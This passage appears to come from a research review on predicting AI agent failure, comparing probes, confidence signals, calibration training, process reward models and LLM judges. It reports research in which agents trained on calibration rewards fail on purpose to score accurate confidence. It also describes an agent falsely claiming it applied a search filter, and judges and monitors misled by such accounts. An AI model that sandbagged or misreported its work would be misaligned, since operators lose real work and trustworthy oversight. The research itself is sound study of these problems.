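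Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each answer was correct by comparing it with the reference answer, and it agreed with human experts 90% to 95% of the time on a sample. Grading errors matter most when successes are rare. If the judge accepted 5% of the wrong answers on Humanity's Last Exam, that would add about 22 false successes to roughly 50 real ones.

HTC takes milliseconds to run, but it needs token probabilities, and most of the strongest commercial models don't provide them. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues used stated confidence in their own system partly for this reason. Even with token probabilities, users would have to refit HTC whenever an agent changes, because further training can alter how those probabilities relate to success.

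### Predicting success from activations

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. These activations contain information that may never appear in the output. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) trained two kinds of small classifier, called probes, to predict an attempt's outcome from the activations.

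Latent Trajectory Dynamics measures how the activations move during the attempt. It compares the activations h and h′ at successive points, such as the end of the agent's reasoning and the end of its action, using

distance = 1 − (h · h′) / (|h| |h′|)

The distance is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Another measure divides the straight-line distance between the start and end of the path by its total length, so an agent that wanders gets a low value. A logistic regression combines 28 such features.

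The Action Representation Probe takes the final layer's activations at the end of each action, averages them over the attempt, compresses the thousands of averages to 64 numbers and feeds those into a logistic regression. It leaves out the final "submit" command so that the regression can't just learn how attempts end.

The researchers tested both on 200 Bash command-line tasks, 1,014 SQL database tasks and 971 Python tasks, with at most ten turns per task. Programs, rather than a model judge, checked the results. The agents used three small open models: Qwen2.5-Coder in two sizes, and DeepSeek-Coder. The table gives AUROC for the average token probability, HTC and the two probes.

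| Task and model | Success rate | Token probability | HTC | Dynamics probe | Action probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bash, Qwen 14B | 33.5% | 0.627 | 0.743 | 0.761 | 0.814 |
| Bash, Qwen 7B | 30.3% | 0.510 | 0.575 | 0.629 | 0.704 |
| Bash, DeepSeek 6.7B | 22.5% | 0.482 | 0.698 | 0.727 | 0.650 |
| SQL, Qwen 14B | 71.3% | 0.624 | 0.743 | 0.771 | 0.842 |
| SQL, Qwen 7B | 67.4% | 0.702 | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.837 |
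| SQL, DeepSeek 6.7B | 50.0% | 0.454 | 0.726 | 0.624 | 0.788 |
| Python, Qwen 14B | 51.0% | 0.555 | 0.655 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Python, Qwen 7B | 47.3% | 0.509 | 0.684 | 0.659 | 0.718 |
| Python, DeepSeek 6.7B | 35.6% | 0.520 | 0.645 | 0.670 | 0.784 |
| Average | | 0.554 | 0.697 | 0.697 | 0.761 |

Mammen and colleagues emphasise that the best AUROC in each of the nine settings came from one of their probes. The action probe was best in eight of them, and it is the one worth using. The dynamics probe did no better than HTC on average, so access to activations doesn't help by itself.

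ECE would be a poor way to choose between these signals. After calibration, the average token probability on DeepSeek's Python tasks had the lowest ECE in the study, 0.002, but its AUROC was only 0.52. The action probe had a higher ECE on the same tasks, 0.040, but a better Brier score (0.179 against 0.230).

Under the bell-curve assumption used for the customer-service detector, an alarm with an AUROC of 0.761 would catch about 39% of failures while wrongly flagging 10% of successes. HTC, with an AUROC of 0.697, would catch about 29%. The improvement is useful, but the better alarm would still miss most failures.

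The probe may also be detecting hard tasks instead of bad attempts. Activations contain a lot of information about the task, and many of the SQL questions concern the same databases, so the probe could learn that questions about a certain database are often answered incorrectly. Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task would settle this, as the paired design in BOBA did for reviewers.

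In live use, the probe would take less than 0.05 milliseconds per action, because the model calculates the activations anyway. But only someone who runs the model can read those activations, and each model needs its own probe. It is unclear whether the results extend to much larger models working for hours.

### Comparing signals on the same attempts

In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) compared signals that take less computation across five models and four sets of tool-use tasks, including the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-Bench. They calculated token probabilities only for the agent's actions, asked the agent to assess its finished work, and reran each task three times to see whether the new attempts agreed with the original.

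How well token probabilities predicted success depended heavily on the rule for combining steps. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom, averaging the score over all turns gave an AUROC of 0.725. Using only the first turn's score gave 0.228, so an alarm on low first-turn scores would have flagged mostly the wrong attempts. Of 240 combinations of score, rule, model and task set, 91 had an AUROC below 0.5. Many of these could be chance, since some sets contained only 10 to 13 successes or failures, but 21 were clearly below 0.5. No rule was reliable everywhere, so users would need to test their chosen rule on their own agent and tasks.

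The next table shows the extra work per task and the AUROC of the best variant of each signal, averaged over models and task sets.

| Signal | Extra work | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 0.628 |
| Agent's assessment of its own work | One model call | 0.691 |
| Agreement on which actions to take | Three more attempts | 0.705 |
| Agreement on the outcome, according to a judge | Three more attempts and three judge calls | 0.686 |
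| Agreement between final messages | Three more attempts and a small language model | 0.603 |

Picking each signal's best variant after seeing the results favours signals with many variants. Token probabilities had at least a dozen and still came next to last. Agreement on the outcome had only one, so its score of 0.686 is probably more dependable than the slightly higher score for agreement on actions. Self-assessment, in which the agent estimates the probability that its work is correct, seems to perform best for the resources it uses, but its AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.85 on one task set and between 0.23 and 0.66 on the airline tasks.

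Any of these signals should at least outperform a trivial one. Lin and colleagues tested four models on attempts of up to 50 steps and found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently outperform a forecast based only on the current step number. Combining all the steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the attempts, so they recommend measuring calibration separately at each checkpoint.

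Agreement between attempts can also mislead because an agent can fail the same way every time. GPT-4o mini succeeded on only 11% of telecom tasks, so the judge mostly compared failures with each other, and the AUROC of outcome agreement fell to 0.34. Rerunning a task also requires a copy of the environment, because a company can't issue a real refund three more times to check the first one.

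## Training an agent to predict its own failure

The methods described so far correct an agent's confidence or replace it with another signal. Developers can also train the agent to state better probabilities. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, a program gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes higher-reward outputs more likely.

### A reward for accurate confidence

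If an agent states confidence c and the outcome is Y, a common reward is 1 − (c − Y)². The squared difference is a divergence score, the same one that the Brier score averages. A success stated at 0.9 earns 0.99 and a failure stated at 0.9 earns 0.19. If the true probability of success is p, the average reward is

p[1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − p)[1 − c²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

Only the last term depends on c, and it disappears when c equals p. With p = 0.3, the average reward is 0.79 for stating 0.3, 0.43 for stating 0.9, and 0.70 for stating 0. A scoring rule is strictly proper if stating the true probability always gives a higher average reward than stating any other value. The similar reward 1 − |c − Y| isn't proper. With p = 0.3, its average is 0.7 − 0.4c, so the agent does best by stating 0.

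An agent that forecasts its own success can raise its reward by failing on purpose. The term p(1 − p) is zero when either failure or success is certain, so an agent that deliberately fails and predicts it gets the full reward of 1, while one that tries and has an even chance of success gets at most 0.75 on average.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced RLCR, a training method that combines a reward for correct answers with a penalty for inaccurate confidence. The reward for each answer is Y − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and c is the model's stated confidence from 0 to 1. If c matches the probability p that the answer is correct, the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², so answers that are more likely to be correct get a higher average reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that require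 combining facts from two passages. They removed one or both passages from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE, six other datasets | AUROC, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, plus a classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
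| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The classifier is a second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right. It came close to RLCR on the training questions but was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones on other datasets. On mathematics it ranked answers better than RLCR did (0.78 against 0.67), so the clearest advantage of RLCR is that it needs only one model.

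### Search raises confidence and code lowers it

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, extended this kind of training to agents that use tools. They first compared a smaller Qwen model without tools, with tools, and with tools it had been trained to use. To keep the comparison fair, they measured average confidence only on questions that all three versions got wrong.

Web search made the model more confident in its wrong answers. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, its average confidence in them rose from 0.88 without tools to 0.90 with search and 0.95 after training. Running code had the opposite effect. On a set of mathematics problems, the average fell from 0.97 without tools to 0.91 with code and 0.89 after training. Xuan and colleagues suggest that an agent can see something is wrong when a program crashes, whereas a search nearly always returns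 something, relevant or not.

The experiments tested search only on factual questions and code only on mathematics, so the effect might partly depend on the subject. The improvement from code is also modest, and the agent is still badly overconfident, with 89% confidence in its wrong answers.

### Scoring each step against the final outcome

RLCR scores one confidence for one answer, but an agent on a long task needs a probability of success at every step, before the outcome is known. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Ashutosh Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B to estimate this. After choosing each action, the agent states its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the whole attempt will succeed. When the attempt ends, its outcome becomes the label for every step.

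The agent makes six attempts at each training task. In the simplest version, the reward for a step is

r = 1 − (c − Y)² + 0.1 × 4c(1 − c) + 0.2e

where e is 1 if the agent stated its confidence in the required format and 0 otherwise. The middle term is largest at c = 0.5 and stops confidence from collapsing to 0 or 1. Training then strengthens or weakens the agent's tendency to produce that step in proportion to

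(Y − average Y) + (r − average r)

with both averages taken over the six attempts. An agent therefore gets credit for succeeding and for stating an accurate confidence.

As a side effect, the middle term shifts the best confidence to report from p to (p + 0.2) / 1.4, so an agent with a 5% chance of success should report 18%. The paper doesn't work this out, but it follows from the formula.

### Recorded attempts, and what the step number gives away

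Hathidara first trained the model on recorded attempts at household chores in ALFWorld, text adventures in TextWorld, and tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Given a recording up to some step, the model had to output the next action and a confidence level. The table shows how well several signals separated steps of successful attempts from steps of failed ones in new recordings.

| AUROC | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
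|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, untrained | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Stated confidence, trained | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Step number and output length alone | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| Trained confidence, with their effect removed | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |
| Token entropy, untrained | 0.741 | 0.667 | 0.806 |

Part of the rise in AUROC from near 0.5 to between 0.68 and 0.85 comes from the model learning to state a confidence at all. A missing or malformed confidence counts as 0.5, and in a related WebShop test the untrained model used the right format only 8% of the time. On the steps where the untrained model did state a confidence, its AUROC was 0.61 in ALFWorld and 0.62 in TextWorld. WebShop had too few such steps to tell.

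In two of the three environments, step number and output length predict success better than the trained confidence does. Failed attempts tend to run longer, so an agent still working at step 25 will probably fail, and a signal can score well just by falling with each step. After removing the effect of both factors, the trained confidence still scores 0.63 to 0.81, while the untrained confidence drops to about 0.5, so training added information beyond step number and output length.

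In the last row, the untrained model's token entropy scored higher than trained confidence in ALFWorld, 0.741 to 0.681. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and low entropy indicates certainty. Trained confidence scored higher in TextWorld and WebShop, although the WebShop recordings contained only about 20 successful steps. Training also made entropy much less useful in those two environments, where its score fell to 0.40 and 0.43, so a developer can't count on having both signals.

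The exact reward hardly affected AUROC in WebShop, where six versions, including the improper 1 − |c − Y|, scored between 0.82 and 0.88. But AUROC would not show whether an improper rule had pushed all the confidences towards 0 or 1.

### Training the agent on its own attempts

In the main experiment, the agent played ALFWorld itself. It trained on 45 tasks and was then tested on 128 new ones. A control agent received the same training but was rewarded only for success and format, not for accurate confidence. In the table, "early" means the first three steps, where the step number alone has an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance.

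| Reward for confidence | Attempts that succeeded | Early AUROC | ECE, all steps | Success rate, most confident 10% of early steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 20.1% | 0.689 | 0.419 | 49.3% |
| None (control) | 18.8% | 0.708 | 0.429 | 46.5% |
| Brier | 19.4% | 0.761 | 0.115 | 56.1% |
| Balanced Brier | 19.7% | 0.765 | 0.114 | 60.9% |
| Brier with dispersion | 18.9% | 0.790 | 0.054 | 63.5% |
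| Balanced Brier with dispersion | 20.3% | 0.737 | 0.053 | 65.7% |

The balanced versions give successes and failures equal weight within a group of attempts. The dispersion versions replace the middle term of the reward with one that favours confidence values far from the group's average.

All four rewards raised early AUROC by 0.05 to 0.10, while the control raised it by 0.02. Consider an alarm that wrongly flags 10% of the early steps in successful attempts. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, it would catch about 28% of the early steps in failed attempts before training, 31% with the control, and 35% to 44% with the four rewards.

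The fall in ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12 is less impressive than it looks, because an agent could get an ECE near zero by giving the same forecast at every step. Successful attempts were about a quarter as long as failed ones, so they supplied 5.7% of all steps. Always forecasting a 5.7% chance of success would give a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored 0.044 to 0.054. The first three steps are a better test because about 20% of them come from successful attempts, and a constant forecast scores about 0.16. On those steps the trained agents scored 0.137 to 0.157, slightly better than the constant forecast, while the untrained agent scored 0.229. Platt scaling might have achieved much of the improvement over the untrained agent without any retraining.

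Some of the remaining error seems to come from the reward itself. With about 5% of steps leading to success, the formula (p + 0.2) / 1.4 predicts an average stated confidence of about 0.18 for the simplest version, and the actual average was 0.16. The two versions without that term had about half the ECE.

### Hard tasks or failing attempts

As with the activation probes, a good AUROC may come from recognising hard tasks rather than attempts that are going wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two software tasks that one agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores every attempt with its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 attempts. Within either task its AUROC is 0.5, because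 all ten attempts get the same score.

On benchmarks with many tasks, a failure predictor can get a high AUROC by identifying which tasks are difficult. In the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, more than 99.93% of the pairs used to calculate AUROC compared different tasks or different models. A predictor given only task difficulty scored up to 0.945.

Hathidara therefore also compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, and then compared them only at the same step. The ranges in the last column cover the four rewards.

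| AUROC | Untrained | Control | Rewarded for confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two attempts, before any feedback | 0.562 | 0.568 | 0.642–0.700 |
| Any two attempts, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.708 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Different tasks, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.858 | 0.848–0.897 |
| Same task, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.571 | 0.585–0.661 |
| Same task and same step, all steps | 0.633 | 0.646 | 0.607–0.685 |

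Hathidara's main test, chosen before the experiment, was the same-task comparison over the first three steps, and none of the four rewards passed it. On the tasks that allowed a before-and-after comparison, the estimates fell by 0.03 to 0.09. Those comparisons used only 7 to 13 tasks, because a task counts only if the agent solved it on some attempts and failed it on others, so they could have missed a moderate improvement. One reward beat the control by 0.127, but on only five tasks.

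The untrained agent could already predict the outcome of a single attempt a little better than chance, with a same-task, same-step AUROC of 0.633. It was also good at telling hard tasks from easy ones once it had seen some feedback. But at the first step, in a test on 64 tasks with random sampling turned off, it gave exactly 50% every time. After training, it could tell hard tasks from easy ones at that step too. This makes sense given the reward, because when all six attempts at a task fail, training lowers the agent's confidence on that task from the first step onwards.

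Training lets the agent predict failure perhaps a step or two earlier in attempts that can last 30 steps, which may not be worth much. If an operator had let the agent attempt only the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence, 36.2% of attempts would have succeeded without training and 34.9% to 36.2% with it.

The distinction also determines what an alarm should trigger. If the task is too hard for the agent, restarting will probably fail again, so it makes more sense to skip the task or pass it to a stronger model. Restarting helps when only this attempt has gone wrong. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded attempts under a fixed token budget and found that stopping bad attempts early helped only when same-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93. The early monitors they tested scored 0.50 to 0.55. Hathidara's agents scored somewhat higher, though on different tasks,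 and were still far below that range.

### A second environment and a single training run

In TextWorld, the same-task AUROC rose in the early steps but not over whole attempts. It rose by 0.265 at the first step and by 0.070 over the first three, and both intervals exclude zero. But the average over the first three steps rose only from 0.476 to 0.506, where 0.5 is chance, and the control reached 0.517 without any reward for accurate confidence. These results are not evidence that the agent learned to spot failing attempts. The experiment also can't show that the calibration reward caused the early gain, a limitation acknowledged in the paper's appendix.

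Live training in WebShop was inconclusive because the agent almost never succeeded (0.9% of attempts before training and 1.6% after). In ALFWorld, a 14-billion-parameter model improved from 0.697 to 0.729, which could be due to chance.

Each live result comes from a single training run, and the published intervals account for the choice of test tasks but not for variation between training runs. Two offline WebShop runs with identical settings gave AUROCs of 0.613 and 0.676, a difference about as big as the live gains. All four live runs beat the control, which is some evidence that the gain is real, but the ranking of the four rewards means little. The environments are simple text games and a toy shop, so the result may not carry over to a strong agent that works for hours on real software.

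### Can an agent gain by failing predictably?

Proper scoring rules were designed on the assumption that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956. An agent that predicts its own success breaks it, because the agent can always make itself fail.

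Whether an agent gets more reward by trying or by giving up depends on how much weight the reward gives to accurate confidence relative to success. If the confidence term has weight k, an agent that succeeds with probability p and accurately states that probability gets an average reward of p − kp(1 − p), while one that gives up and states 0 gets zero. Giving up is therefore better whenever p is below 1 − 1/k. This never happens at k = 1, but at k = 2 it happens on every task where the agent has a less than even chance of success.

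Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, tested this on single questions with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table gives the model's accuracy on a version of the question set that Damani and colleagues used.

| Reward for confidence | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
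| Brier, k = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Brier, k = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Logarithmic, k = 1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With k = 2, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as the formula would suggest. It sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The logarithmic rule is also proper, but its penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit, and giving up earns a higher expected reward than trying when the chance of success is below 65%.

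Models don't always exploit this loophole. Setting k = 2 reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems but did no visible harm on another, even on hard problems that the model solved only a third of the time. Damani and colleagues found that a model trained with the logarithmic rule gave up completely in a toy guessing game but kept nearly all of its accuracy on ordinary questions.

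A reward that should have been safe produced a more worrying result. When Xuan and colleagues trained their 3-billion-parameter search agent with k = 1, accuracy on Natural Questions fell to 22.3%, compared with 43.1% under ordinary training. ECE improved from 0.528 to 0.091 and AUROC from 0.600 to 0.941, so the training would have looked very successful to anyone who checked only the confidence scores. The Brier score was also 0.091. ECE and the Brier score are equal when every confidence is 0 or 1, so the agent had probably learned to give most questions a confidence near 0 and the rest a confidence near 1.

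The proof that k = 1 is safe assumes that the agent's confidence is already accurate. Early in training it isn't, which may explain the result. An agent that always states 0.9 earns 1.8p − 0.81 on average, which is negative if p is below 45%. It would immediately do better by giving up and stating 0, even though learning to state p would eventually be better still. This can't fully explain the result, because the model that Damani and colleagues trained was also very overconfident at the start and kept its accuracy.

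Xuan and colleagues removed the incentive to give up by changing the reward so that any correct answer earns at least 1 and any wrong answer at most 0. Accuracy recovered to 45.5%, but much of the improvement in calibration disappeared, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.303.

Hathidara's reward gives success and accurate confidence equal weight at each step, which corresponds to k = 1. Success rates barely changed in ALFWorld and rose from 14.6% to 26.2% in TextWorld, so there is no sign that the agents failed on purpose. The ALFWorld result is only weak evidence against deliberate failure, because the control, which had no incentive to fail, didn't improve either. Training may have been too brief to change how the agents acted. How rewards are summed also matters. If a designer rewarded accurate confidence at each of 30 steps but success only once, k would be close to 30, and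 an agent could earn more reward by giving up, even on tasks it would usually solve.

Using the agent's stated confidence to trigger an alarm during training creates another problem. Suppose the system stops any attempt whose confidence falls below 0.2 and records it as a failure. An agent that states 0 then causes the failure it predicted and gets the full reward for accuracy. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study forecasts that affect the events they predict, such as a published prediction of a bank run. They prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule there are situations in which an inaccurate forecast scores higher than an accurate one. A developer could avoid this problem by letting attempts run to the end during training and turning on the alarm only afterwards.

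Another safeguard is to let the reward for confidence change only how the model states its confidence, not how it does the task. Damani and colleagues tried this on a model already trained for correctness. The model kept its accuracy of 62.0%, and its confidence was reasonably calibrated, with an ECE of 0.08. But the AUROC was only 0.53, which made the confidence almost useless for picking out wrong answers.

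## Process reward models and generated checkers

An agent that learns to forecast its own success can sometimes get a higher reward by failing. A separate verifier can't raise its reward this way, because it only scores work the agent has already done. Developers can train a verifier on past attempts or have a model write a program that checks the result. Trained verifiers tend to be too generous, while generated programs are more often too strict.

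### Learning from results or from steps

An outcome verifier reads a finished solution and predicts whether it is correct. Training one requires only many solutions whose final answers a program can check. But a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning still counts as correct, so some of the labels are misleading.

A process reward model scores each step instead. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral. The verifier learned to predict these labels and scored a whole solution by multiplying its step probabilities. In one test, verifiers chose among 100 solutions to each of 234 recent exam questions in mathematics and science. The process verifier chose a correct solution for 72.9% of the questions, the outcome verifier for 63.8%,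 and a majority vote for 61.3%. The two verifiers were trained on different data, but the process verifier also did better in a smaller experiment where both were trained on the same solutions.

The advantage of step-by-step supervision over outcome supervision may not be fundamental. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) points to recent successes in learning from outcomes alone, or from step labels derived from outcomes.

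### Step labels from repeated attempts

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the human labellers with a language model that finishes the solution eight times from each step. If three of the eight continuations reach the right answer, the step's soft label is 3/8. Its hard label is 1, because a hard label is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise.

The soft label estimates the chance of success from that point on, which is what an alarm needs. With only eight continuations, this estimate is typically off by about 17 percentage points when the true chance is 0.375.

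The hard label instead records whether at least one continuation succeeds. If each of eight continuations has a 20% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. A verifier that predicted hard labels perfectly would give this step a score of 0.83, and anyone who read that score as the chance of success would overestimate it by 63 percentage points. Wang, Li and colleagues trained on hard labels because these fit a standard language-model pipeline. They used the scores mainly to choose among solutions, which only requires ranking the solutions correctly.

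Both labels also depend on which model finishes the work. *Athena* (2025) notes that a strong model can recover from a wrong step, while a weak one may fail even after a correct step. A verifier trained on one model's continuations may therefore estimate another model's chances of success incorrectly.

### Scores that overstate the chance of success

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, tested how well such scores match actual success rates. Six small open models solved the 500 competition problems in MATH500 and the 60 problems in the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a harder competition. The researchers had each model continue each of its partial solutions eight times, then compared the share of continuations that succeeded with the verifier's score. The main verifier was a 7-billion-parameter process reward model from the Qwen family.

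The table gives each solver's success rate in a single attempt and the verifier's expected calibration error (ECE) before and after correction.

| Solver | MATH500: success | ECE before | ECE after | AIME: success | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.6% | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.4% | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.6% | 0.237 | 0.152 | 2.7% | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 69.7% | 0.155 | 0.141 | 9.3% | 0.401 | 0.087 |
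| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.9% | 0.098 | 0.086 | 8.9% | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1 Llama 8B | 67.3% | 0.131 | 0.091 | 7.8% | 0.476 | 0.076 |
| R1 Qwen 7B | 75.6% | 0.110 | 0.086 | 14.1% | 0.508 | 0.069 |

Most of the error came from scores that were too high. Park and colleagues conclude that the verifier overestimates weaker solvers most. This holds on MATH500, but on AIME the error is largest for the strongest solver and smallest for the weakest. This may be because the weakest model makes obvious mistakes on hard problems, while a better one writes plausible steps that don't reach the correct answer.

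The way developers train these verifiers probably explains part of the overestimate. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which Park and colleagues cite for their main verifier, recommends hard labels when repeated continuations are the only source of labels. The verifier's input also doesn't identify the model that will finish the solution, so the verifier can't lower its score for a weak one.

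### Correcting the scores with quantile regression

Park and colleagues collected new partial solutions to 500 training problems and estimated each partial solution's chance of success from eight continuations. They then retrained a small part of the verifier to give low, middle and high estimates instead of a single one. The true success rate should fall below these estimates about 10%, 50% and 90% of the time, respectively.

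This method is called quantile regression. For an estimate r, an observed success rate s and a target quantile β, the loss is

β × max(0, s − r) + (1 − β) × max(0, r − s)

For the low estimate, β is 0.1. The loss is 0.18 when the estimate is 0.2 too high and 0.02 when it is 0.2 too low. Because an overestimate adds nine times as much loss as an underestimate of the same size, training lowers the estimate until only about one success rate in ten falls below it.

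Temperature scaling and similar methods worked less well, especially on AIME. They give the same correction to every solution with the same score, whereas the retrained verifier can also use the question and the current step.

As with HTC on Humanity's Last Exam, much of the improvement on AIME may come from the verifier learning that most attempts fail. For Llama 3.1 8B, a verifier that always output zero would have an ECE of about 0.03, better than the corrected verifier's 0.078. Park and colleagues don't report AUROC, so it is unclear whether the correction also made successes easier to tell from failures.

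### How many more attempts to make

A calibrated score can determine how many attempts a problem needs. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the number needed for a probability C of at least one success is

N = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

With C = 0.99, a problem needs seven attempts if p is 0.5 and 21 if p is 0.2. If the verifier estimates 0.5 but p is actually 0.2, seven attempts have only a 79% chance of including a right answer. An overestimate leads to too few attempts, so Park and colleagues use the low estimate in the formula and cap the number of attempts at 64. The original verifier then picks the answer. The table shows accuracy on MATH500.

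| Solver | One attempt | Always 64 attempts | Number set by original score | Number set by low estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% (1 attempt) | 46.2% (41 attempts) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.6% | 64.4% | 46.7% (1 attempt) | 62.2% (23 attempts) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% (1 attempt) | 83.7% (15 attempts) |
| R1 Qwen 7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 75.7% (1 attempt) | 85.7% (20 attempts) |

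The corrected verifier kept most of the benefit of 64 attempts with 36% to 77% fewer attempts. The original verifier almost always led to a single attempt. With a 99% target, the formula allows a single attempt only if the score is at least 0.99, so the original verifier must have scored nearly every problem that high before the solver had written anything, possibly because an empty solution has no wrong steps.

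On AIME, the low estimates were so small that the solvers used 91% to 100% of the maximum number of attempts. Llama 3.2 1B made all 64 attempts on every problem and got 1.7% of them right. An operator might do better to treat such a low estimate as an alarm and stop, or pass the problem to a stronger model, as Park and colleagues suggest.

### Why agents are harder to score

All of these tests used mathematics, where a model can easily restart from any step. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) points out that an agent may have sent an email or deleted a file, which can't be undone and retried repeatedly to see what happens next. The paper instead derives step scores by comparing an agent after reinforcement learning with its earlier version, so it needs no separately trained verifier. *AgentPRM* (2025) does train a verifier, to predict the chance of eventual success after each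 action and account for how the steps depend on one another. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether an intermediate step is correct, so labeling steps remains difficult for both people and programs.

A simpler option is to have an existing language model judge the finished attempt. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 such judges on 1,302 attempts by web agents at tasks such as shopping, posting on forums and managing IT requests. Experts labelled every attempt. Two people labelled a subset, and they agreed with each other about success 89.3% of the time.

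No judge had a precision (the share of accepted attempts that had succeeded) above 70%, so at least 30% of the attempts each judge accepted were failures. Lù and colleagues conclude that this severely limits the judges' usefulness. The judges are more useful as alarms than their precision suggests. The counts below are calculated from the published rates for the paper's GPT-4o judge on WebArena, one of the five benchmarks.

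| | Judge accepted | Judge rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded (119) | 106 | 13 |
| Failed (191) | 45 | 146 |

Used as an alarm, this judge would catch 76% of the failures and wrongly flag 11% of the successes. Of its flags, 92% would be correct. Only 70% of the attempts it accepted were successes, largely because most of the attempts failed. If the agents succeeded 90% of the time and the judge's error rates stayed the same, only 3% of the accepted attempts would be failures, but more than half of the flags would be false alarms. The attempts come from four agents of very different ability, so the judge may also have done better by recognising weak agents and hard tasks.

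The benchmarks' own checking programs missed 44% of the successes. One rejected a full sentence containing the correct answer, "Acadia National Park", because it required an exact match. On WebArena, these programs scored Qwen2.5-VL slightly above GPT-4o, while the experts scored GPT-4o nine points higher. Calibrating an alarm against such programs will build their errors into it.

### Verifiers that adopt the agent's mistakes

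Lù and colleagues also looked at why their GPT-4o judge accepted failed attempts as successes. In one case, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row, but its reasoning described this as the requested item, and the judge accepted that description. In another, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim, although no filter was active.

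A verifier that reads the agent's reasoning can repeat the errors in it, and when it does, agreement between the two is very weak evidence that the agent is right. The judges of customer-service agents had a similar weakness, because they gave too much weight to a confident last message. In its 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic reports that an agent's biased reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it.

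Showing a judge more evidence may not improve its precision much. A GPT-4o mini judge had a precision of 60.7% when it saw neither a screenshot nor a text version of the final page, and 62.1% when it saw both. The judge seems to have relied mostly on the agent's account of its own actions.

Another approach is to withhold the agent's account of its work from the verifier. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, planted 46 faults in three programs that handle sequences of requests. A verifier that started in a fresh context, without the builder's conversation or tests, caught more of them than the builder's own tests did (p = 0.006), though it occasionally wrote a test with the wrong expected result. A verifier that used another company's model caught no more faults, so separating the context seems to have mattered more than changing the model in this small study.

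### Programs that reject valid work

A verifier can also be a program that a model writes for one task. It takes little compute to run and gives a clear yes or no, but it has to accept every valid solution, including kinds it wasn't written for. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models write checkers for 222 tasks involving tool calls, changes to databases and apps, and software repairs. It then tested the checkers on 1,566 valid and 3,427 invalid solutions the models had not seen.

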